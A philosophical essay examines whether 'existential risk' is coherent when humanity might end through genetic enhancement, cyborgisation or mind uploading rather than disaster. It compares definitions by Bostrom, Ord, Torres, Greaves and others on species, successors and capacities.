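# Existential risk and self-modification: what would count as death or extinction

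## What existential risk means and the argument that it is incoherent

Researchers usually define an existential risk as a risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential. Common examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and badly designed artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term this meaning in 2002, and it has since become the subject of a research field that estimates the probability of such risks and advises on where money should go. Some philosophers doubt that the term is clear enough to support this work, especially when it is applied to futures in which people turn themselves into something else rather than die in a disaster.

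Suppose humanity changes itself over two hundred years. In the early decades, parents begin editing their children's genes, first to prevent disease and later to improve memory and lengthen life. After four or five generations, nobody alive could have children with a person born today. Meanwhile, surgeons replace damaged brain tissue with devices that do the same job, and then healthy tissue with devices that do it better. Towards the end, people move their minds to computers, a family or a town at a time. In year 200, the last human body stops working and nobody builds another. Nobody has been killed or coerced. The minds on the computers remember their childhoods, keep promises they made before the move, and still argue about politics. Has humanity died out?

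A biologist counts no human organisms, while a historian finds unbroken records of the same families, firms and lawsuits. If the biologist's count is the right test, an existential catastrophe happened without anyone noticing, and people who worked on existential risk should have tried to prevent it. If the historian's records are the right test, preventing the change might have been a mistake.

### What the definitions count as humanity

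*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gave the first definition of an existential risk: one "where an adverse outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life ...". The paper sorts the bad outcomes into four classes. In a "bang", a fairly sudden disaster ends intelligent life from Earth. In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity, meaning beings descended from or made by humans whose capacities far exceed or differ from theirs. A "shriek" produces posthumans, but only within a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation arises but drifts, gradually and irrevocably, until the things people now value have all but disappeared. Three of the four classes depend on what happens to posthumanity, so self-modification was part of the concept from the beginning. Under this scheme, people who never managed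 to change themselves at all could have suffered an existential catastrophe for that reason.

The definition that writers now quote most often came eleven years later, in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). A risk is existential under this definition if it threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and drastic ...". The added word "premature" means before technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as is feasible. "Desirable", also added, explicitly puts a value judgement into the definition. Bostrom also stipulated that by "humanity" he meant Earth-originating intelligent life and not the species *Homo sapiens*, because he saw no reason to think that the biological category tracks what people have reason to value. If people used technology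 to change themselves until they could no longer interbreed with present-day humans, "this need not be in any sense a catastrophe", but permanently preventing that kind of change might be one.

Toby Ord, a philosopher whose book *The Precipice* (2020) brought the subject to a wide readership, gave a shorter definition: "An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's longterm potential." He called any risk of such destruction an existential risk. His definition refers to "humanity" instead of "Earth-originating intelligent life". Ord did not limit the word to the human species, though a reader who saw only that sentence would probably think he did. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, he explained that he focused on humans because they are "the only beings we know of that are responsive to moral reasons". He added that "humanity"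 should include any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to.

Bostrom and Ord both use "humanity" broadly, to cover *Homo sapiens* and successors of the right kind, but they differ on which successors count. Bostrom's wording requires intelligence and an origin on Earth, while Ord's requires moral agency and some line of descent from people. Suppose a plague kills every human and, ten million years later, the descendants of raccoons build cities. Intelligent life from Earth continues, but humanity in Ord's sense is gone, because the city builders are not descended from people. Convergence Analysis, a research group, prefers the phrase "humanity or its descendants" for this reason, and cites a 2009 paper in which Bostrom wrote that the fate of such a substitute species would not strictly belong to the future of humanity. His 2013 paper uses the term inconsistently. Within a few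 lines of equating humanity with Earth-originating intelligent life, Bostrom considered a new intelligent species filling "the niche vacated by an extinct humanity", which makes sense only if "humanity" there means the human species or its line.

In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015), the philosopher Émile P. Torres used two cases to argue that a definition gives the wrong results whether it is about the human species or, more broadly, about intelligent life from Earth. In the first, the Problem of Good Extinction, natural selection slowly turns *Homo sapiens* into a wiser, healthier and more altruistic species. A definition about the human species has to count this as a catastrophe. In the second, the Problem of Bad Extinction, the first uploaded mind belongs to a religious extremist. It copies itself many times, and the copies make themselves far more intelligent than any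 human, destroy humanity, settle the cosmos and live happily. The human lineage has ended violently, but by the 2002 definition no existential catastrophe has occurred, because intelligent life from Earth has survived and its potential looks intact. Under the 2013 wording, Bostrom can reply that a cosmos full of fanatics is not a *desirable* development, but this reply works only for someone who already agrees about what is desirable.

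In the two-century case, Bostrom's and Ord's definitions agree. The minds in the computers come from Earth, they are intelligent, they respond to moral reasons, and people gave rise to them. If uploading works as its advocates hope, humanity in the broad sense has not gone extinct, and its potential may even have grown. Finneron-Burns, however, concludes in *‘Humanity’* that humanity would have ended if all people uploaded their minds, even if the machines could do everything humans can. She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On her account, it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct.

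### Three kinds of change and three kinds of extinction

The two-century case groups together several processes that affect different things. Self-modification is the general term for people deliberately changing their own bodies, minds or heritable traits. Changes to heritable genes affect the population over generations. The parents who order the edits stay as they were, and each child lives one continuous life, but the membership of the species shifts. *Homo sapiens* could disappear in this way without anyone dying earlier than they otherwise would.

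Cyborgisation, the progressive replacement or extension of human organs by machines, can happen within a single life. The brain is the organ that matters most for the argument. No single operation looks like a death, but a patient who has enough of them ends up with little or no living tissue. Uploading transfers a mind from a brain to a computer that reproduces the brain's processes. According to Bostrom's 2002 paper, a successful upload would preserve the original mind's "memories, skills, values, and consciousness". The human organism is gone afterwards, and theories of personal survival disagree about whether the person has survived or has died and left a copy behind.

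The most useful vocabulary for the species-level outcome comes from Torres (2023), *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*. Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* disappears forever, whether or not it leaves successors. Final extinction happens if it disappears forever and leaves none. Normative extinction happens if there are successors but they lack some attribute that one considers essential or especially valuable. In Torres's example, which resembles the two-century case, genetic engineering produces a posthuman species within a generation or two, its members connect their brains to the internet and stop ageing, and the remaining *Homo sapiens* die out. Torres counts this as terminal extinction but not final extinction.

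The two-century case also involves terminal extinction, though people could disagree about the date. It might fall around the fifth generation, when interbreeding with today's humans becomes impossible, or in year 200, when the last body stops. It is also uncertain whether the extinction is "forever", because uploads who had kept human genomes on file might one day grow human bodies again. Final extinction has not happened, because Torres counts anything that comes after humanity as a successor, even a machine that killed everyone in order to make paperclips, so the uploads qualify. Torres's picture of succession fits the case a little awkwardly, since it suggests one population making way for another, whereas here the same individuals, or what pass for them, carry on.

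Whether the case is one of normative extinction depends partly on whether the computers produce any experience at all, which perhaps nobody in the story can check. Torres describes a world exactly like ours except that its "humans", who hold jobs, write poetry and go to bars, feel nothing. Many people would call such a world worthless. If the uploads are like that, their takeover is as bad, on this view, as if nothing had followed humanity. The answer also depends on which attribute a person considers essential. If the uploads are conscious, someone who considers consciousness essential will find no normative extinction, but someone who shares Finneron-Burns's view that human bodies matter will still find it. The answers for this one history are therefore yes, no and "it depends", even though everyone involved can agree on every physical event in it.

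### The objection step by step

Torres's 2015 essay contains an early form of the objection. It asks what exactly "intelligent life" and "potential" refer to, and finds no way to settle disputes about either. Put in full, with self-modification at its centre, the argument runs like this:

1. There can be a risk of loss only where there is something to lose.
2. Anything that can go out of existence has conditions of survival: it outlasts some changes, and others end it.
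3. What is at stake in existential risk is humanity, and radical self-modification leaves humanity's conditions of survival unsettled.
4. So in futures of radical self-modification, nothing settles whether an existential catastrophe has occurred.
5. Those futures are among the main ones that the concept is for, and a concept that gives out there has failed.
6. So the concept of existential risk is incoherent.

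The first two steps are close to common sense. If a thief melts down a bronze statue, the bronze survives and the statue does not, so an owner who complains of a loss must mean the statue. The definitions refer to *potential* rather than to an object, but potential also belongs to somebody. If the uploads of year 200 fill the galaxy with art and science, they fulfil humanity's potential if they are humanity, and otherwise replace it with the potential of something else. A more radical response is to define the catastrophe by a loss of expected value, without specifying whose potential is lost, which is one of the options Greaves surveys in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

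The argument depends mostly on step 3, which is a claim about every candidate for the thing at stake: the species, its capacities, humanity as a particular valued thing, and the individual people. The objector has to show that each candidate either lacks clear conditions of survival or is the wrong thing to care about. A defender needs only one candidate that passes both tests and a reason for choosing it. Researchers who study concrete dangers often manage without choosing one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how artificial intelligence might end civilisation, classes biological human extinction as existential on the explicit assumption that humanity's prospects would end with it. It adds that an assessment in which successors could preserve those prospects "would need to define continuity" and revise the classification. The assumption may be harmless for a scenario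 in which machines kill everyone, but it does not help with the two-century case, where continuity is in dispute.

Step 5 needs defending as well, because plenty of useful words have unsettled cases, and nobody gives up the word "alive" because of viruses. The objector's answer is that self-modification matters more to this subject than viruses do to most uses of "alive". The 2002 classification supports that answer, as does the 2013 paper, in which Bostrom linked most of the biggest existential risks to possible breakthroughs that would expand people's power over the external world "or our own biology". But an engineered virus also comes from power over biology, and the deaths it would cause are clearly deaths. The objector would therefore have to show how many of the futures that concern the field involve the unsettled kind of change.

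The word "unsettled", which appears in step 3 and which step 4 relies on, is also ambiguous. It could mean that the definition yields two opposite answers, that speakers have different things in mind, that there is no sharp line to find, that the answer depends on values about which people disagree, or that nobody can decide anything on the basis of the concept.

### Five charges behind the word "incoherent"

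These five charges are separate. Each needs its own kind of evidence, so proving one does little to prove the others.

The most serious charge of incoherence is that the definition contradicts itself. To show this, the objector has to fix one meaning for every word in the definition and then derive either that the same event both is and is not an existential catastrophe, or that no possible event could be one. Torres discussed an apparent contradiction in 2015. Bostrom had called existential risks "terminal" but counted among them some outcomes that people would survive. These claims conflict in ordinary English, but Bostrom had stipulated that "terminal" covers a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life as well as death, and Torres granted that this stipulation removes the conflict. The same test applies to Bostrom's claims that ceasing to be *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe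 and that never being able to do so might be one. They contradict each other only if an existential catastrophe is by definition the loss of the species, which Bostrom had denied.

A charge of equivocation, by contrast, requires an actual argument whose premises are true in one sense of a word but whose conclusion requires another. The term "existential risk" is certainly used in two senses. Bostrom's 2002 definition is about intelligent life from Earth, but he followed it by saying that an existential risk is one where "humankind as a whole is imperiled". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre in Cambridge, used to describe such a risk on its website as one to "the existence of our entire species". Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* distinguishes the canonical definition from a colloquial one, on which the term just means the end of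 *Homo sapiens*.

Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, pointed out that two people can both say they oppose human extinction although one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other would be glad to see a superior successor replace it. Torres concluded that the statement is meaningless without further details. This is good evidence of confusion between speakers, but not yet of a bad argument. It would be a bad argument to say that nearly everyone supports the aims of existential risk research because nearly everyone wants to prevent human extinction. The premise is plausible in the narrow sense, but the conclusion needs the broad one. A writer who picks one sense and keeps to it has answered the charge of incoherence, whatever other people mean by the word.

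Borderline cases, to which a vague word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, are harder to eliminate because they remain after a writer has chosen a sense. Ord accepted some vagueness about how much of humanity's potential must be lost. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, by Convergence Analysis, quotes him as leaving "the thresholds vague", so long as the greater part of the potential is gone and very little remains. The word "humanity" is vague too. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a heap of sand. One surviving human may not be humanity, but it is unclear whether two or three would be. She takes this as a sign that "all living humans" is not a very useful definition of the word.

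A series of small steps, such as the operations in the two-century case, would support this charge if competent speakers who agreed on all the facts still could not say where along it humanity stops. They must agree on the facts because hesitation can also come from ignorance. If they hesitate because they do not know whether a brain implant preserves consciousness, a better theory of consciousness might resolve their hesitation.

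Critics object that the concept of existential risk depends on disputed values, and Bostrom partly agrees. He noted in 2013 that a risk is a prospect that someone evaluates negatively, so how serious it is depends on a standard of evaluation. Torres raised the same objection to the term "potential". A transhumanist, who wants people to use technology to go beyond present human nature, may measure potential by growth in productivity and knowledge. An anarcho-primitivist may think that humanity will fulfil its potential by returning to hunting and gathering. Torres saw no "facts of the matter" that could decide between them. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) also object on political grounds. They argue that the field's dominant approach builds utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions into its definition (longtermism gives great moral weight to the far future), and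 that most people do not hold those values.

A survey could test that last claim, but showing that the dispute has no right answer would take an argument about the nature of ethics. Even then, a concept can be widely disputed without being incoherent, as the concept of injustice is. Torres's own repair, tentatively proposed in 2015, made the definition depend more on values by defining the group at risk as the current population or "any future population that we care about". The field has also been inconsistent about how much the definition depends on values. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that if it really were better not to exist, a voluntary end of humanity should not count as an existential disaster. By 2013 he counted every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, including any that turned out to be relatively benign.

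The remaining charge, that the concept fails to guide action, contradicts Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk can serve as "a strongly action-guiding principle for utilitarian concerns". He offers a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In year 150 of the two-century case, a world government might have to decide whether to ban uploading permanently. If existential catastrophe means the end of *Homo sapiens*, maxipok favours the ban. In Bostrom's sense, the ban might itself be the catastrophe. If the government were instead deciding whether to deflect an asteroid, maxipok would favour the same choice on every reading. Testing the charge therefore means going through the choices people actually face and counting how many resemble the decision about uploading.

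## If what is lost is the human species

The simplest answer is that an existential catastrophe destroys a biological species, so humanity ends when the last *Homo sapiens* dies. This test requires no theory of what makes life worthwhile, and researchers who study sudden disasters use it without much trouble. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, confines a review of possible causes to the question "what could kill everyone, and how likely is it to happen?" An asteroid that kills everyone ends the species on any definition. Self-modification is harder to judge because it might end the species without killing anyone, and whether it has done so depends on where biologists draw the boundary between species.

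### Where the species stops

Biologists use more than twenty definitions of "species", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species*, and philosophers disagree about whether one or several are correct. The best-known definition describes a species as a group of organisms that can mate with one another and produce fertile offspring. Horses and donkeys are different species by this definition because their offspring, mules, are sterile. Another definition groups organisms by a unique shared ancestry, and a third by the ecological niche they share. *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity* (Rueda, 2022) identifies three marks that generally go with being a species: common descent, a similar genome and the potential to interbreed.

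None of these definitions mentions reason, language or morality. Mutation and chance make it unlikely that every member of a species will share a particular trait for as long as the species lasts, and the traits that do become common often occur in related species too. Many biologists and philosophers therefore think of a species as a lineage, a single branch of the family tree, and hold that an organism belongs to it because of its parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that humans "are not essentially rational beings or social animals or ethical agents".

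In a heavily edited population, Rueda's three marks give different results. Descent is intact, since every child has human parents. Genetic similarity falls with each edit, but there is no agreed threshold for how far it may fall. Interbreeding with today's humans stops at some point, perhaps in the fifth generation, as in the two-century case. Yet each generation could still have had children with the one before it. A ring species shows a similar pattern in space. Neighbouring populations around the ring can mate and populations at distant points cannot, but all of them count as one species. The edited generations form such a chain through time, and the interbreeding definition does not specify whether to compare the fifth generation with its parents or with people who died a century earlier.

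The ability to interbreed is also an odd thing to care about for its own sake. Suppose a clinic sells an edit whose only effect is to stop people from having fertile children with anyone unedited, and in time everyone has it. By the interbreeding definition, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, although daily life would be unchanged. A different set of edits could double the human lifespan and abolish anger without affecting fertility, and by the same definition people would still be *Homo sapiens*.

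A cyborg with an unaltered genome is the easiest case for a biologist. She has human parents and human DNA, and she may have human children. She stays in the species however much of her brain surgeons replace, at least until so little living tissue is left that it is doubtful whether there is still an organism to classify. Species membership depends on descent and reproduction, so it is hardly affected by changes to the mind, which are what worry people most about cyborgisation.

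Uploads have no working genome and do not mate. If they multiply, they do it by copying, and the interbreeding definition of a species does not apply to anything that reproduces asexually. Shea (2016) finds the same problem in *Not So Human, After All?*, an essay on the genetically engineered castes of the *Red Rising* novels. One caste, the Pinks, may be sterile clones, who would belong to no species under this definition, a result Shea finds disconcerting. A definition based on ancestry fits uploads slightly better, because each one derives from a particular human being. But biologists have never had to decide whether being scanned from someone, rather than born, counts as descent. The natural conclusion is that an upload is not a member of *Homo sapiens*, and that a world of uploads has lost the species.

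Even then the loss may not be complete. *On the Death of Species* (2018), following Delord, distinguishes three ways a species can be extinct: it may have stopped contributing to its ecosystem, it may have no living members, or the information needed to propagate it may have vanished. If the uploads still have human genomes on file, that information survives, but it is unclear whether bodies grown from it would belong to the same species. Finkelman and Siipi, in *The Extinction and De-Extinction of Species*, consider the same problem for animals that scientists might bring back. On one view, the new animals are only copies and do not belong to the old species. This view fits some definitions of "species" but not others.

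Shea concludes that biologists did not design their definitions for questions like these, and that the right way to draw a biological distinction often depends on one's purpose. A conservationist who wants to measure biodiversity can use several definitions side by side and learn something from each, but someone who wants to know whether humanity has died out needs one answer.

### Extinct without dying out

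A species can disappear without its line dying out, which biologists call pseudoextinction. According to *Pseudoextinction*, an entry in Frozen Evolution's online textbook of evolutionary biology, the average form of a species drifts until specialists start to treat the later population as a new species, but nothing has died out "in the true sense of the word". The entry adds that true pseudoextinction is rather rare in most groups, and that a considerable number of supposed cases arise because palaeontologists tend to give one species different names in successive layers of rock.

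The boundary between earlier and later species in a single lineage is partly conventional. Early and late members really do differ, but speciation is usually so gradual that, as the philosopher David Hull argued, there is no principled place to put a precise boundary. The human species also began gradually. *Deciphering African late middle Pleistocene hominin diversity* tentatively describes an origin in phases, with local forms diversifying between 350,000 and 200,000 years ago, and populations then spreading, mixing and perhaps giving rise to anatomically modern humans over the next hundred thousand years. Since nobody can identify the first generation of *Homo sapiens*, a gradual end would probably have no identifiable last generation.

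The usual marks of a species can conflict even without genetic engineering. Neanderthals interbred with *Homo sapiens* but kept a distinct anatomy. *Evolution of Homo in the Middle and Late Pleistocene* suggests classing such groups as "allotaxa", which differ in form but can reproduce together. *Delineating species in the speciation continuum* would put Neanderthals and modern humans in one species because genes flowed more or less freely between them. The paper also calls the choice ethically important and allows that non-scientists might have a say in it, which suggests that the boundary is not simply there to be discovered.

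Definitions of a species can conflict if the human lineage splits. Suppose half the world refuses genetic editing and the other half edits itself until the two groups can no longer have children together. The refusers have not changed, and by the interbreeding definition they are still *Homo sapiens*. But Shea points out that under a strict ancestry definition, either both branches belong to the old species or neither does. The refusers could therefore stop being *Homo sapiens* because the other group edited itself. Researchers who study human evolution do not always follow this rule. *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins* finds three cases in which an ancestor species must have lived on alongside its descendant if the usual family tree is right. The early hominin *Paranthropus aethiopicus*, for example, overlapped with *Paranthropus boisei* for more than half a million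 years. In the divided world, whether humanity had gone extinct would depend on which naming rule people adopted, and the refusers would have no reason to care about the answer.

### Replacing the species on purpose

Rueda describes how people could bring about such a change deliberately. Gene-editing tools can delete, replace and insert genes, and changes that children inherit accumulate. Radical enhancement, perhaps with genes from other animals, would raise abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans. Over a very long time, the edited genome would become so different from the human one that a human and a posthuman could no longer have viable children together. Rueda treats this as the point at which the two groups diverge.

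Rueda then argues for doing it. He starts from the bioethicist Julian Savulescu's view that people who are going to have a child ought to have the one who can be expected to have the best life, and applies it to humanity as a whole. He argues that most people want humanity to have descendants, and that if posthuman lives would be better than human ones, humanity should make sure its descendants are posthuman. His Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity holds that there is a moral duty to direct enhancement towards "a posthuman existence that is substantially more valuable than its predecessors".

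Combined with strict impartiality between species, the principle leads to a duty of self-extinction. Rueda imagines that each posthuman life contains twice the welfare of an average human life. A posthuman population just over half the size of the human one would then contain more total welfare, and a utilitarian who cares about the total should accept the end of *Homo sapiens* in exchange for it. By extinction, Rueda means that humanity gives way to a better successor, and he warns against confusing this with death. He calls it a possible "ultimate altruistic act".

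Rueda rejects the principle on three grounds. One is the problem of replacement. Large parts of the population would refuse to take part, so humans and posthumans would probably have to live side by side, and one group might dominate or attack the other. A supporter can answer that a mixed world may still be better than a world with no posthumans. Rueda replies that the principle aims at complete substitution, so a partial one would not satisfy it. This is not a strong reply, since someone who wants complete substitution would usually still have reason to prefer a partial one to none.

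His objection from intergenerational justice is that the benefits would go mainly to posthumans, while others would bear the burdens. Earlier generations would live through the social disruption and fund a programme that competes for money with work on poverty and climate change, and laboratory animals would suffer in the research. Supporters can point out that enhanced humans would also benefit along the way, and that posthuman lives might be so good and last so long that they outweigh these burdens. But posthumans may never exist. If an asteroid or a nuclear war ended the project halfway, the sacrifices made for them would have been for nothing.

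The remaining objection, which Rueda calls the alignment problem, is that posthumans might not value what people had planned for them. Bostrom has defended posthuman capacities by appealing to things humans already value, such as health and intelligence. Rueda counters with another transhumanist claim, that humans can no more imagine posthuman capacities than a chimpanzee can imagine human ones. If so, humans are in a poor position to know what posthumans will want. Posthumans might even be dissatisfied with their own welfare and arrange for a further species to replace them.

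Rueda's objections are good reasons to be wary of the project, but they concern conflict, unfair burdens and ignorance of what others will value. None of them counts the end of *Homo sapiens* as a loss in itself. If the change were peaceful, burdened no one unfairly and left the posthumans glad of it, none of his objections would remain. The species boundary matters little even to the alignment problem. Rueda thinks the uncertainty about values is greater because two species are involved, but a barrier to having children together does not make anyone's mind harder to understand. A change in the mind would, and that can happen whether or not a new species results. He also leaves open whether modest enhancements, which he does not reject, would eventually produce a new species if people kept making them.

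### The species ends and nothing seems lost

In the Problem of Good Extinction, people slowly evolve into a wiser and kinder species. Nobody plans the change, so the case avoids the drawbacks that trouble Rueda. Torres names the new species *Gedanken experimentus* and imagines that it learns how to build technologies that could destroy the universe, and how to ensure that nobody ever uses them that way. The line never splits or dies out, so this is a pseudoextinction, but under the species criterion it counts as extinction, just as a plague that killed everyone would.

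Torres stipulates that the new species is better by uncontroversial standards. A critic may doubt that such standards exist, but the argument needs only the judgement that turning into *Gedanken experimentus* is far less bad than everyone dying. Even a person who felt some regret about the change could agree to that. The case does not show that evolution will produce a better species. Finneron-Burns remarks in a footnote that a species descended from humans would probably have higher capacities "due to the way evolution works". But natural selection favours reproduction, whether or not intelligence increases, and she mentions elsewhere a future in which people evolve to be extremely numerous and unintelligent.

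A defender of the species criterion could try to exclude pseudoextinction. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, distinguishes two ways in which the human species could end: by turning into something else, or by dying out "without any meaningful replacement or continuation". If only dying out counts, *Gedanken experimentus* is no longer a problem. But suppose selection, or careless editing, turned people into placid animals that graze and never speak. Their line would continue, so under the amended criterion, nothing would have been lost. The defender could answer that grazing animals are not a *meaningful* continuation of humanity. That is surely right, but the criterion now depends on something other than the species or its line.

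Under the first of several definitions Greaves considers, Candidate Definition 1.1, an event is an existential catastrophe if and only if it "is the extinction of the human species". The first of her two objections is that the species will end at some point whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will eventually run down. If humanity survived for as long as physics allows, its end would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions, so only premature extinction could be one.

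Adding the word "premature" is an easy fix, but it requires some idea of how long the species ought to last, and biology doesn't provide one. Bostrom cites an estimate that 99.9% of all species that ever lived on Earth are extinct, and nobody can say which of them died out too soon. In the two-century case, it is hard to see how anyone could decide whether the species ended prematurely in year 200 without first deciding whether the uploads lost anything by leaving it.

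Greaves also objects that a takeover by successors need not be a catastrophe. She goes further than Torres, because her successors need not descend from humans. They could be enhanced posthumans, artificial intelligences or a competitor species that arose by mutation, provided they have the intelligence and sentience that make humans special. Like Bostrom, she thinks that the species concept does not track what matters. She judges this from an impartial point of view, so a reader with a special attachment to human beings may reject her conclusion for the competitor species. To reject Torres's case as well, the reader would need a much more particular attachment, to the taxonomic category itself.

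### The species survives and humanity may not

If the species can end harmlessly, its end is not sufficient for an existential catastrophe. Conversely, Finneron-Burns describes three cases in which *Homo sapiens* is still alive but, she suggests, humanity is over.

In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves so few people, perhaps one man and one woman, that they can barely meet their needs for survival and reproduction and can never rebuild the population. A total utilitarian, who adds up the welfare in every life, would prefer this to nobody surviving, so long as the remaining lives were worth living. Finneron-Burns expects most people to ask what the point is. The case only slightly weakens the species criterion, because a biologist might regard so few survivors as a species that is dying out. Similarly, ÓhÉigeartaigh holds that a catastrophe causes extinction only if it eliminates virtually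 everyone and leaves any survivors "unable to sustain themselves or reproduce". With that allowance, the criterion gives nearly the answer Finneron-Burns wants, and the remaining disagreement is over a short delay before extinction.

The Stupid Virus is a harder case for the species criterion. In this thought experiment, a virus spreads across the Earth and removes people's ability to reason. They can no longer use complex language, make art or do science, but they are healthy and have plenty of children. They are still *Homo sapiens* by every biological test, and there may be eight billion of them, so the species criterion implies that nothing has been lost.

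It does not quite follow that humanity has ceased to exist. If a cure arrived a century later and the victims' grandchildren began to talk, we would naturally say that humanity had recovered, which implies that it had existed all along in a damaged state. Someone who thinks reason is part of what humanity is would instead describe the century as a gap in humanity's existence. This disagreement matters for a theory of what humanity is, but the species criterion fails either way. If no cure ever came, the species would survive even though nearly everything existential risk researchers want to protect would be lost.

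In the Hell on Earth scenario, every human being lives a wretched life, perhaps because of a climate disaster or a totalitarian world government. Finneron-Burns suspects that most people would not consider humanity to have survived, because nobody is flourishing. She offers no survey, and her suspicion is doubtful. People who suffer under a tyrant are still people, and the tyranny is terrible because it is happening to them. She notes a similar ambiguity in the philosopher Johann Frick's view that there is reason to preserve humanity only in a flourishing state. This could mean that flourishing is part of what humanity is, or that it makes humanity worth preserving. The second reading fits this case better, because humanity still exists, though in a condition so bad that, as Finneron-Burns points out, extinction might come as a relief.

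Last Man Standing and Hell on Earth are therefore weaker objections to the criterion than The Stupid Virus, but anyone who calls them existential catastrophes needs a reason other than the survival of the species. The usual definitions cite the loss of humanity's potential. Only someone who thinks that nothing but the species is at stake has to deny that a permanent version of any of these worlds would be an existential catastrophe.

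The end of the species is still a good proxy when a disaster kills everyone and leaves no successors, because everything else people might care about in humanity ends at the same moment. For a population that edits or uploads itself, the criterion gives different answers under different definitions of "species", and sometimes no answer. That supports the claim that self-modification leaves humanity's conditions of survival unsettled, at least if humanity is the species. A more serious fault is that the criterion would give wrong answers even if biologists agreed on a single definition with an exact cut-off. *Gedanken experimentus* would still count as a catastrophe, and the victims of the virus as a success.

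## If what is lost is intelligence or moral agency

In Finneron-Burns's virus story, people remain *Homo sapiens* but lose their ability to reason. Anyone who thinks this would be a disaster has some grounds for saying that reason, or something close to it, was what mattered about humanity. Bostrom and Ord took roughly this view when they used "humanity" broadly, to mean *Homo sapiens* and any successors with the right capacities. On this view, the two-century case would be a loss only if the uploads lacked those capacities.

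### Why capacities seem to matter more than the species

People who explain why human extinction would be worse than the extinction of some other mammal mostly list things that humans can do. Finneron-Burns quotes a typical list from Frick: complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, music, science and a sense of history. The list doesn't include DNA or fertility. Every being with all these abilities has so far also been human, so nobody has had to choose between the abilities and the species. Self-modification could separate the two. Bostrom held only that leaving the species *need not* be a catastrophe, which allows that some ways of leaving it would be.

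Ord did not think that only humans count morally, and he allowed that animals, the environment and creatures elsewhere in the cosmos might matter too. Humans are central to his definition because they can examine the world and decide to do what is best. If they fail, he wrote, that "upward force" will vanish. He used the broad sense, which includes successors, because a new kind of moral agent could exert the same force.

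Greaves identifies two things that make humans special among the species now on Earth. Humans have a much higher capacity for well-being than most other animals, which she calls a high degree of sentience. They are also intelligent enough to have developed technologies that raised their numbers and living standards, and they alone have a realistic prospect of settling space. She rejects the extinction of the human species as the test for existential catastrophe. Replacing it with the extinction of "intelligent and sentient life on Earth" also fails, because location cannot matter in itself. If Earth became uninhabitable while people thrived on other planets, the emptiness of Earth would not be an existential catastrophe. Dropping the reference to Earth would make the definition too narrow, because the survival of an unrelated alien civilisation would not make up for the loss of everyone from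 here. Her Candidate Definition 1.2 therefore counts an event as an existential catastrophe if and only if it is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". She considers this about the best definition in terms of extinction, but an incomplete one, because it leaves out futures in which people survive but live badly, such as under a permanent world dictatorship.

Bostrom, Ord and Greaves therefore emphasise different capacities. Intelligence and moral agency matter in these arguments largely for what they make possible, whereas sentience allows a life to go well or badly for the one who lives it. The three normally occur together in present-day humans, so the choice between them makes little difference now, but it could matter a great deal in a population that had redesigned itself.

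### Enhanced people, cyborgs and uploads

An enhanced population meets all three requirements if the enhancements work as intended. Edited people who remember more and live longer are still intelligent, have feelings, and can act on moral reasons. But if parents choose edits that make their children brilliant and perfectly obedient, after a few generations nobody can question an order on moral grounds. Under Candidate Definition 1.2, this is not extinction, because intelligent, sentient life continues, although Ord's upward force is gone. Edits that abolished grief by dulling all feeling might instead leave people able to reason about right and wrong but remove much of their capacity for well-being.

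What a cyborg society loses depends on whether its implants support experience. A surgeon can check that an implant sends the same signals as the tissue it replaces. If the implants also support experience, the society keeps everything that anyone considers essential to its survival. If they don't, its members may talk, work and vote as before while their experience dims or disappears. Asking them about their experience would not reveal the loss, because implants that send the same signals would also produce the same answers.

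Conscious uploads are the best case for the broad sense. Finneron-Burns does not count them as humanity, but grants that they could make scientific discoveries, have a culture and feel emotions. They would not catch diseases or, without nerves, feel physical pain, and they might have far more leisure. If abilities and flourishing are all that matter, it is hard to see what would be lost.

The definitions classify unconscious uploads differently. Bostrom's 2013 wording requires intelligence and does not mention experience, so the uploads count as surviving intelligent life, though their civilisation might still fail his further test of desirable development. Under Greaves's definition, extinction occurs when the last conscious person dies. Ord's definition gives no clear answer, because it is uncertain whether something that feels nothing can respond to moral reasons or only behave as if it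 does.

Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, examined two assumptions under which unconscious successors could be worth having. The first is that memories, beliefs and desires consist only in the functions they perform, with no feeling required. An unconscious upload could then have psychological continuity with a past human, meaning an overlapping chain of such states, and on some theories it would be the same person. The second is that knowledge, achievement and satisfied desires are good for someone who never experiences them. If both assumptions were true, the upload could have a good life, and people could survive human extinction without being aware of anything. Erler doubted both, and thought few people would want extra years in a condition like sleepwalking, even if they became superb pianists or finished an ambitious novel that nobody would ever consciously read. This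 argument appeals to intuition and is not a proof, but someone who would place no value on such years in her own life needs some special reason to value a whole civilisation living that way.

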